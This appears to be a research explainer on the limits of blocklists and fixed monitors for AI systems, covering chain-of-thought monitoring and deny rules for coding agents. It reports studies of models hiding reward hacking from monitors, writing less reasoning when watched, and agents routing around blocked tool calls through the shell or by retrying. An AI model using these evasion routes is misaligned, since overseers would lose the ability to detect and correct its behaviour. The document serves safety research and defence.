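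If a model has the same small chance of slipping at every token and a typical CoT is 1,000 tokens long, then GPT-5.5 Thinking slips about once in 250 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol once in 550 and Astra once in 2,000. Even at Astra's rate, only about 0.7% of 10,000-token CoTs would be free of slips. These estimates are rough because real slips won't be spread so evenly, but they show why a list could still catch a model like Astra on long problems and miss it on short ones.

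Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the reverse of what happened in the small open model, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the CoT. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. So a model may become good at avoiding listed words even if its developer never penalized any of them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, similarly conclude from the UK institute's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

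Astra also seems better able to do without written reasoning. The UK institute estimated that, with no CoT, Astra solves mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes half the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol does so for problems that take 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Skaf and colleagues had to penalize short responses because their models could otherwise have stopped reasoning, which would have led a small model to the wrong answer. A model like Astra can skip the reasoning and still be right on many problems, leaving no text for a list to search.

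OpenAI did not find reasoning hidden in ordinary text. Its researchers asked Astra to secretly solve a math problem while doing a programming job, and they chose problems that the model needed at least 1,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that could read everything the model did and wrote caught it every time. This agrees with Schulz and colleagues' findings and suggests that detection is easiest to avoid on tasks that take little reasoning.

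Most of these results come from telling a model to control or conceal its reasoning, so they measure its ability to do so and provide little evidence about its inclination. OpenAI came closer to testing inclination when it instructed Astra to break into a decoy storage system. In some runs, OpenAI mentioned that a monitor was reading the model's reasoning but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote far less in those runs, and some of its successful break-ins came with no written reasoning.

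## Is the list at fault, or does training against any monitor fail?

Training can defeat many kinds of monitor, not just word lists. But word lists are unusually easy to defeat, because a model can often change its wording and keep the behaviour. Some monitors that respond to the behaviour itself have held up for hundreds of training steps.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalizing a model when a chain-of-thought monitor flags it can suppress the visible evidence faster than the behaviour. Google reported a similar effect in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent.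 The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before.

A count of hacking-related words would have fallen during Google's run, but a much better monitor might have raised fewer alarms too. To tell whether the list or the training is responsible, researchers need to keep the training the same and change the monitor.

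### The same training with different monitors

Jiang, Li and colleagues came close to that comparison in *HACKTRACE* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems. They stated in the prompt that any program that passed the visible tests would count, even one that recognized the test inputs and printed the expected answers. Without a monitor, 82% to 91% of the passing solutions were cheats.

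The researchers then gave the model a reward of 1 for passing and subtracted ten times a monitor's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. One monitor based its score on how often words appeared in the program. It was more flexible than a handwritten list because it had learned from labelled examples how strongly each word suggested cheating, but it still relied on the program's vocabulary.

At first, this monitor had a 96% chance of ranking a cheat as more suspicious than an honest solution. By step 240 the chance was 14%, much worse than guessing, and 46% of the passing solutions were cheats. The monitor gave 339 of 344 cheats a score below 0.5.

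Most of those cheats contained no comments, the notes programmers write for human readers. In the researchers' original collection, 93% of cheats of this type included a comment identifying the shortcut. The monitor had probably relied on these comments, which have no effect on how a program runs.

A second monitor used 22 features of the submitted files, such as whether the program read its input and how many of the expected answers appeared in it. The model didn't get around this monitor within 240 steps, and only 1.2% of its passing solutions were cheats. These 22 features are also a list, so enumeration can't be the whole problem. The deciding factor is probably how much a model loses by avoiding an item. A program that prints memorized answers has to get them from somewhere, but it doesn't need any particular comment. This explanation is incomplete, though, because seven of the features,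 which measured things like memorized answers and unread input, allowed 10.5% cheating when used alone.

A third monitor read the model's internal activity as it wrote the code. A strong penalty based on this monitor cut cheating to 1–5% of passing solutions. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%, so the model hadn't just stopped passing. The monitor also flagged 96% of the cheats that the vocabulary-based monitor had missed.

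Training against a fixed monitor doesn't always fail. But the evidence for this comes from a single model trained for at most 360 steps, and nobody deliberately searched for ways around the successful monitors.

### Why predictable mistakes are worse than random ones

A monitor can make many mistakes and still work if the mistakes follow no pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it could pass by tampering with the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times.

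They first penalized the model whenever a real monitor raised an alarm. One monitor was a language model acting as a judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking.

The researchers also knew which attempts were hacks, so they could simulate a monitor by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

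The rewards show why random mistakes do less harm. Passing the tests earned 3 and code that compiled earned 0.5, so an undetected hack earned 3.5. An alarm cost 3. With a 90% accurate simulated monitor, a hack earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

The model solved about 35% of problems honestly at the point where hacking usually took off, and the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of honest attempts. An honest attempt therefore earned about

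0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work paid better. On these figures, it does so whenever the simulated monitor's accuracy is above 82.5%.

A list that catches 90% of hacks produces a different result because an unlisted form of hack earns 3.5 on every attempt. A list's consistency makes it easy to apply and check, but it also makes the list's mistakes easy to exploit. Building the simulated monitor in practice would require already knowing which attempts are hacks.

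The language-model judge made predictable mistakes too. It was more likely to miss a hack that came with an explanation or printed test results. During training against this judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose to 29%, and the share with labelled test results rose to 21%, compared with 5% for each in runs without a monitor. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single trick accounts for the failure.

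Accuracy before training poorly predicted how well a judge would work. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that had performed about equally on a fixed set of examples, and the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Switching to a new judge afterwards helped only somewhat. In three runs where the original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, three judges not used in training still lost 30% to 34%.

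### When a monitor reports zero

Zhou and Tao tested what a very low score from a monitor means after training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming problems, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test, usually because it simply returned the answer the visible test expected.

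Two of the monitors measured how early the model settled on its answer. Each cut off the written reasoning partway through, had the model answer immediately, and checked whether that answer matched the model's final one. A memorized answer is available from the start, so an early match is suspicious. One monitor checked at five points in the reasoning, and the other checked once, a quarter of the way through. The third monitor was a probe.

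Before using the monitors in training, Zhou and Tao tested them on 256 old attempts, half of them hacks. The monitors that passed their entry test had a 73% to 78% chance of ranking a hack above an honest solution. A language-model judge scored 50.5%, about the same as guessing, so they left it out. They then trained the model three times against each remaining monitor.

| Monitor used in training | Monitor's score | Hacks among final outputs, by run |
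|---|---|---|
| Early-answer check, five points | Median of 0 in every run | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early-answer check, one point | Median of 0 in every run | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Probe | Near 0 from the first step | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| None | Not applicable | 98% (one run) |

With the early-answer checks, runs with a median score of zero had hacking rates from 9% to 94%. The three runs with each monitor differed only in their random starting conditions. Average scores were no better at indicating how much a run hacked. With the single check, the run that hacked most had a lower average score than the other two.

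In the hacking runs, the models kept hacking but delayed giving the answer. In one run, all 128 final outputs began with the same sentence about reading the tests carefully, and 119 of the 120 hacks then returned the visible test's expected answer. A check early in the reasoning found only general remarks about planning. An honest program is longer and can take many forms, so it can score zero simply because an early attempt rarely matches the final version exactly.

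The training rules made a score of zero easy to reach. They penalized the model only when it settled on an answer earlier than in its other attempts at the same problem, so there was no penalty if every attempt delayed equally. The rules also required at least 200 characters of reasoning, which could include filler.

The probe failed because Zhou and Tao read it at a different position from the one where they had validated it, so its near-zero score is not evidence of evasion. They had validated it at the end of the model's code. During training, their software added a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, along with the answer "Yes", and read the probe after that. Its scores there were about one in a billion from the first step, before training could have taught the model anything. The model was in effect training with almost no monitor, and about 96% of its final outputs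 were hacks.

Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often hacking takes over or to say which monitor is better. The KL penalty was also weak (β = 0.0001), so little held the model near its starting behaviour. The runs with less hacking might have changed if training had continued past step 120, since hacking took over in the others anywhere between steps 28 and 96. But a few runs are enough to show that a low readout doesn't establish good behaviour. Zhou and Tao could tell the runs apart only because they had hidden tests that weren't used in training, a simple case of the out-of-band checks discussed later.

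### When does a penalty produce honest behaviour?

Zhou and Tao adapted their experiment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), where training against probes produced both honest and evasive models. According to Zhou and Tao, the outcome depended on detector strength, regularization strength and optimization pressure. At β = 0.0001, reward hacking and evasion were common. Honest behaviour appeared when both the KL penalty and the penalty for detected deception were high enough.

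This fits the earlier log-odds formula. A strong detector and a large enough penalty can make cheating earn less reward on average than honest work, and more optimization then reduces cheating. The KL penalty can't change which behaviour earns more reward, but it can keep the model from moving far enough to find a form of cheating that the detector misses.

Strong regularization isn't always necessary. Jiang and colleagues also ran their experiment at β = 0.0001, with a penalty weight of 10. Their internal-state monitor held cheating to 2.8% of passing solutions, and a probe like the one Taufeeque and colleagues used held it to 2.1%. Jiang and colleagues used a different model and task from Zhou and Tao, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the results.

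An accurate monitor can also fail because the penalty is too small. In some runs, Jiang and colleagues included problems with incorrect visible tests, which no honest program could pass. With a penalty weight of 0.5, their monitor gave successful cheats an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16. A cheat therefore received a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, more than the −0.08 for a failed attempt. About 81% of passing solutions on separate problems were cheats, the same as with no monitor. With the same scores and a weight of 2, a cheat would receive −0.76, less than the −0.32 for a failed attempt.

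A large penalty creates a different danger if the monitor also penalizes honest work. In runs with a weight of 10, one version of the probe deducted almost 2 points on average from honest passing solutions, more than the 1 point they received for passing. The model increasingly submitted nothing. By step 360, 90% of its submissions on separate problems were empty, none cheated, and only 2% passed honestly, compared with 22% under the internal-state monitor. After the researchers refitted the probe with more complete labels, it did not cause this decline.

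Developers can also make it easier for a model to earn reward without hacking. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their hard problems with easier ones, raising the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. The share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%. They combined easier problems with other changes, including more sensitive monitors, in a medical chat task where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. This reduced hacking to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Still, none of their methods fully prevented hacking across the tasks without some loss of performance.

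Regularization may make CoT monitoring less effective. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to reward hack. The model trained with a KL penalty hacked while its reasoning suggested something else, and the model trained without one reasoned openly about the hack. This may be because the penalty kept the reasoning close to that of the original model, which did not tend to hack. But this is a single pair of runs, and the penalty may not have caused the difference.

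### Reasoning that never mentions the hack

A model's reasoning can become useless to a monitor even if no monitor is used in training. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks. For each task, they trained one copy of the model with the right reward and another with a wrong reward, using the same prompts. The reward depended only on the final output, so nothing directly penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

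| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the wrong reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Fair scores for two responses that people had rated equal | Preferring the response from Google's Gemini |
| Coding | A program that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others |

At the end of training, the models with the wrong reward were hacking in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A language model then read the reasoning to judge whether each model was doing what the prompt asked, and it flagged 18% of the hacks.

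On the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times that many. On the judging task, they rarely mentioned that they were favouring one company's model. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code".

A list of suspicious phrases can't solve this. If a model reasons about the word limit in the same way whether or not it goes on to obey it, any phrase that flags the hacks will flag honest work just as often. More precisely, for any list,

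share of hacks flagged − share of honest attempts flagged ≤ *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two sets of reasoning, a measure of how different they are. It is 0 when every text is equally likely in both sets and 1 when they have no text in common. Adding phrases to the list can't raise this limit. A better reader can't either, though it can get closer to it. Yan and Hewitt found that replacing a weaker monitor with a stronger one helped when the reasoning contained a clue, such as a draft program with a bug, but did not catch more hacks on the judging task.

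This limit applies only to monitors that read the reasoning. A program that counted the words in the final response would catch every hack on the writing task. But a developer who knew to check the word count would probably have included that check in the reward.

The reward doesn't have to contradict the prompt for models to leave the hack out of their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt tested this on the writing task by removing the word limit from the prompt. The reasoning became harder to monitor in two of the three models and easier in the other, which tended to list the many topics it was about to cover. The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt mentioned, which didn't include the reward.

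### Training a model to state what earns reward

This suggested a remedy, which Yan and Hewitt call *reward-description training*. It starts by working out what the reward actually favours, without any information about the intended reward beyond the task instructions:

1. During the first training run, save the model's answers to 50 separate prompts every ten steps, along with their rewards.
2. Choose the five prompts whose answers varied most in reward, and have a language model suggest eight descriptions of what earns a high reward.
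3. Show each description to the original, untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward most.

For the judging task, one resulting description said that the reward favoured Gemini's response "regardless of response quality".

The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model. They included the description in the prompt for half of its attempts, but updated the model as if the description had never been there. The model therefore learned to mention the reward's real objective without being told what it was. One coding model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution".

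After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacks instead of 18%. It also produced more false positives, especially among control models on the judging task. The description of these models' correct reward recommended a tie regardless of quality, so a model that repeats it sounds biased even when it is doing what its designers intended.

The models still hacked in 79% of their outputs. Reward-description training makes hacking easier to see, but developers still have to fix the reward.

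### Accidental grading in production

Some developers have accidentally exposed the reasoning of production models to graders that were not lists. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that the code that saw the reasoning in the Claude Mythos error described earlier sometimes included models trained to score responses by preference. The company doesn't know whether this significantly affected the model's reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that language models used as graders had also seen the CoTs of some of its recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grades, and its general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected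 models. The evidence counts against a large effect but doesn't rule out a narrow one. If a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the graded attempts and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning while the general measure stayed the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the models learned to suppress something of this kind at roughly 3%.

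## Can a list of forbidden tool calls contain an AI agent?

A list of forbidden tool calls blocks only those calls, so it can't contain an AI agent that also has a tool for running arbitrary code. Such an agent can usually get the same effect with a call that isn't on the list. Limits on what the agent's calls can reach, such as a closed network or read-only credentials, contain it much better, though they can also block more legitimate work.

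An agent acts through a language model that writes requests. Each request is a short structured text that names a tool, such as one for reading files, and gives its arguments, such as a file name. The software around the model checks the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model keeps making requests this way until it finishes the task.

Deny rules apply at the checking stage. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a rule that gives only a tool's name removes the tool, so the model never sees it. A rule that also gives a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks calls whose arguments match. Deny rules override allow rules, so a user can't make an exception to a broad deny rule by adding a narrower allow rule.

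### Calls and effects

People write deny rules to prevent harmful effects, such as losing data or sending it to a stranger. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a banking task to show how a rule about calls can miss such effects. An agent reads a landlord's notice of a rent increase and has to raise a standing payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has also planted a request in the notice to redirect the user's Spotify payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool for editing scheduled payments, so a rule that matches only the tool's name has to allow both or block both.

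A rule about arguments, such as one that forbids any change of recipient, could separate them. This is feasible because the banking tool has a few arguments with fixed meanings. Coding agents usually have a much more general tool, the shell, whose main argument can be any command a person could type into a terminal. That command can start almost any program on the machine, including one the agent has just written.

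Removing a narrower tool may therefore change little. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 worked on 45 programming tasks without Claude Code's file-editing tools. It edited files through the shell instead and came within one task of its usual score. Agents have also used permitted calls to produce effects that developers meant to prevent, as in the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next described earlier.

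Even the full text of a command may not reveal its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing temporary build files. The command follows instructions stored in the project, so in one project it deletes only the temporary files, while in another it also deletes the source code and its history.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that sees only the request and the command can't block the dangerous version more often than the safe one, because it receives the same text for both.

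| Who approves the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71.6% | None |
| Rule-based checker, with a language model for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Language model that reads the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model with a report of the command's effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers produced the report in the last row by running each command in an isolated workspace and recording what it changed. If the approver refused the command, they restored the workspace. The stricter approver in the third row prevented most of the harm but made ordinary work nearly impossible, whereas the approver given the report could tell most of the twins apart. The tests didn't include an attacker who adapts to this method.

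### Could a better checker predict the effects?

No checker can correctly work out what every program will do, even by reading the whole program and every file it uses. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can always tell which are which.

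The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Now suppose that a perfect checker could tell whether any program will ever delete a certain database. Take any program P and input x, and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. Simulate P running on x, without letting the simulation affect anything outside it.
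2. Delete the database.

Q reaches its second step, deleting the database, if and only if P stops on x. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on Q to determine whether P stops on x. Since this works for every P and x, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works if the second step sends a file to a stranger instead.

The theorem doesn't rule out a conservative checker, which approves a program only if it can show that the program is harmless. It will reject some harmless programs because it can't analyse them. Claude Code works similarly when it checks whether a command only reads data. If it can't fully parse the command, it requires approval.

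The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from making an effect impossible. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the database, nobody needs to predict whether Q will try to.

### An old problem in computer security

Security engineers knew about incomplete blocklists long before AI agents. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses that has included *CWE-184* since 2006. This entry covers products that rely on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. The entry's examples now include an AI agent platform. MITRE advises developers to use blocklists only to detect suspicious activity, and to protect the system by other means, such as a list of allowed inputs.

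In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the firewall designer Marcus Ranum criticized blocklisting as "Enumerating Badness". A typical antivirus program recognized more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. Allowing only those 30 to run would be much easier than listing every virus, and would also stop viruses that nobody had seen before.

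Ranum anticipated and dismissed the objection that a large organization can't know every program it depends on. The objection is stronger for coding agents, whose next task may need a program that nobody expected. One of the 30 permitted programs may also be able to run any code it receives, in which case the allowlist permits nearly everything.

Many people write allowlists like that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created an allow rule for shell commands. Most of those rules allowed either every command or a general-purpose programming language, which permits almost as much.

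Deny rules often block too little. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 lists of denied commands for AI agents, averaging about eight rules each. Among both popular and obscure projects, at least 44% of the lists missed commands that could do what the list was supposed to prevent. To block specific operations completely, the owners would have to add an average of 217 commands.

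Some omissions were oversights involving little-known commands. Others were deliberate, because the commands also had harmless uses. Adding all 217 would be tedious and would block ordinary work.

### How coding agents handle permissions in 2026

Developers now combine rules with sandboxes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default and can write only in the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The operating system enforces both limits on every program a command starts. The cloud version can use passwords and other secrets while setting up the environment, but removes them before the agent begins work.

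Users can allow Codex to access a list of approved domains. For its own staff, OpenAI permits the destinations it expects Codex to need and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to course slides from UT Austin. A University of Vermont guide says the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files. Deny rules do cover that tool, and they work better there than in the shell because a tool that only reads files has a predictable effect.

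Human approval is another common safeguard. Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, requires users to approve tools that modify files or run shell commands, according to its *Tools reference*. But people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them, and Claude Code users approve 97% of theirs.

Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time if they had already seen 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

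Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a language model that judges an action's real effect and whether the user authorized it. Auto mode had become the default on every plan by late 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some actions skip the classifier, including file edits inside the project. For the rest, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

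OpenAI's version reviews only actions that need to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

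Published error rates vary widely with the test. The highest rate for an automated check comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that rate.

| Check | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command each | 86% |
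| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Attacks from outside testers, after improvements | 7% |
| Auto mode | 128 ambiguous scenarios (independent test) | 81% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Artificial cases of planted instructions | 0.7% |

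These figures can't be used to rank the two companies because the tests differ. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 81% partly reflects risky changes that agents made by editing project files, which the classifier never reviewed. That test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has improved the classifier since.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. A deny rule can't make this mistake, because it doesn't check for consent. For the same reason, it will block a deletion that the user explicitly requested. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which helps explain why developers accept its less predictable misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own reviewer doesn't guarantee security and that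 testers misled it.

### What do the restrictions cost?

The rent task shows what different restrictions would allow. To complete it, the agent has to read the notice, list the scheduled payments and change one of them.

| Restriction | Can the agent raise the rent payment? | Can it redirect another payment? | Legitimate work blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the tool for sending new payments | Yes | Yes | Paying a new bill |
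| Allow only the three tools the task needs | Yes | Yes | Anything that needs another tool |
| Allow changes only to the amount of the rent payment | Yes | No | Every other change to a payment |
| Give the agent a read-only credential | No | No | Every payment and every change |

The third restriction suits this task best, though the agent could still enter the wrong amount and the user would need a new rule for the next task. The read-only credential protects the money best, but the user would have to enter the new rent by hand, and the agent could still send account details to someone else. Cutting off the network would prevent that, but an agent usually needs at least a connection to the bank.

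A tighter restriction doesn't always block more useful work. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on calls that a task needed and calls it didn't. They weighted each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the wrong file to 27 for an irreversible payment to a stranger. Two of the defences left almost the same weighted share of unnecessary calls open, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of their ordinary tasks under the slightly tighter one.

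In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how coding agents perform when capabilities are removed. They gave twelve models 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to a list of about 205 domains. Every model's success rate fell, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

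Much of that loss was predictable. The policy made seven tasks impossible, only one of them because of the network list alone. Another 32 remained possible but needed a different method from the benchmark's standard solution, and average success on those fell from 70% to 55%. Success barely changed on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked. An organization could therefore check its usual tasks against a policy before adopting it. The experiment measured only how much the restrictions reduced task success, not how well they would stop an attack.

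### Searching within one task and training across many

An agent can look for a way around a restriction without further training. When a call fails, the model reads the refusal and tries something else. Davidovich and colleagues found that agents rarely gave up early under the strict policy. In runs that hit the network restriction, the system refused an average of 10.5 connections per run. The researchers read 200 restricted runs closely and found that agents used extra resources almost entirely because they were building what they needed in some other way.

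An agent that keeps trying after a call is denied can defeat a deny rule, because another method may produce the effect the rule was meant to prevent. An effective sandbox puts the same limits on the alternatives as on the original call, so trying them mostly wastes time and money.

Agents don't often test such limits. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate that blocked destructive operations refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried the same operation seven times, using every credential it could find, and then reported that the gate had stopped it. Without the gate, agents given a neutral instruction file crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

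Developers can limit an agent's search by capping the number of refusals. Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Suppose each new attempt at a forbidden action has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier. By the best-of-*n* calculation, the agent would succeed 14% of the time before a third refusal and 64% of the time before a twentieth. A real classifier's mistakes aren't independent, but the limit clearly matters.

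What an agent discovers in one session normally doesn't carry over to the next, because the model itself doesn't change. Reinforcement learning does change the model, making a successful workaround more likely on later tasks. A limit on refusals doesn't prevent this, since training can reinforce an attempt that succeeded without any refusals. Eventually the model may go straight to the permitted call, leaving the log of refusals empty.

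A deny rule that a user writes after training doesn't face this kind of pressure, because no training run has rewarded the model for getting around that rule. But the model may still have a general habit of persisting when blocked. Trębacz and colleagues point out that optimizing an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, which is one of their reasons for giving the approval decision to a separate model.

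## When is a list good enough?

A list is good enough when it covers nearly all of the unwanted behaviour and nothing pushes the behaviour toward the forms it misses. Any of four conditions can bring a list close to that:

- Nothing optimizes against the list, so its coverage doesn't fall over time.
- The listed item is itself the harm, and nobody can produce the same harm in another form.
- Every unlisted form costs more than it gains.
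- The optimization pressure is weak relative to the list's coverage.

The log-odds formula puts numbers on the last two conditions. Pressure favours an unlisted cheat only if it earns more than honest work after we subtract its costs. In that case, the list keeps cheating below its level before training only while

(C − H)/β < ln(1/(1 − c))

In the earlier worked example, the reward gap was 0.4 and the coverage was 99%, so this holds while β is above about 0.087. If β is lower, the optimization pressure is stronger and the model cheats more than it did before training, despite the list.

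### Revoked certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. A thief who steals the matching private key could impersonate the bank until the certificate expires. To prevent this, the authority revokes the certificate by adding its serial number to a published list, and browsers with an up-to-date copy of the list reject it.

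Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how Firefox handles about four million revocations across about three thousand lists. Each entry identifies one certificate from one issuer, so it can't block an unrelated certificate the way a ban on words resembling "kill" blocks "skill".

The thief can't get around the list by changing the certificate's serial number. The authority's digital signature covers the whole certificate, so changing one digit makes the signature invalid and the browser rejects the certificate. But a commenter can get around a list of banned words by changing one letter, because readers still understand the word.

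A browser accepts only certificates that trace back to an authority it trusts, whereas a comment filter accepts everything that isn't on its list. The browser's revocation list therefore removes exceptions from an allowlist. To get an unlisted certificate accepted, an attacker has to get a trusted authority to issue it.

Revoking a certificate blocks that certificate, but the person using it may still be able to get another. Someone who has only stolen a bank's key would need to convince a certificate authority that they control the bank's web address. But a fraudster who runs a lookalike site does control its address, and can simply apply for another of the tens of millions of certificates that authorities issue each day.

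A broader entry can make it harder to replace a blocked item. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* describes a separate list for exceptional cases, which usually matches certificates by issuer and serial number but can match them by subject and public key instead. Matching by subject and key would also block a new certificate for the same subject with the same key, but not one with a new key.

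The main difficulty with certificate revocation has been delivering the list. When Mozilla made its comparison, the list that Google's Chrome browser downloaded contained about 35,000 of the four million revocations, or roughly 1%. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025) reports that Firefox's compressed list covered 93% of the certificates that users of a test version encountered. Both lists were incomplete, but issuers know which certificates they have revoked, so nobody had to guess what belonged on them.

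### Filtering documents before training

Training data is a good test of how well a blocklist works when its targets don't adapt, because a web page written in 2015 doesn't change in response to a developer filtering it in 2025.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone cause serious harm. They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. In the full design, they then used a small classifier to choose which of the remaining documents to discard. The classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

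The researchers also tried the list without the classifier. This stronger filter discarded 8.42% of the documents for the main phase of training and 9.36% of those for a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the list alone for the main phase but added the classifier for the final phase, where it discarded 4.96%. So the classifier kept almost half of the documents that the list alone would have removed from that phase.

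O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the unwanted knowledge. On a multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models with a safeguard added after training. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general ability, and they resisted training on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the safeguards added afterward did.

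This is a success for a crude list of terms. Like the C4 word list, it also had a drawback, and the researchers warn that discarding so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

The documents don't change in response to the filter, but training still optimizes the model, and a lending model can reconstruct race from proxies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this model didn't reconstruct the missing biology because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so little of it remains once those are removed. They expect filtering to work less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts. In earlier experiments by other researchers, filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate.

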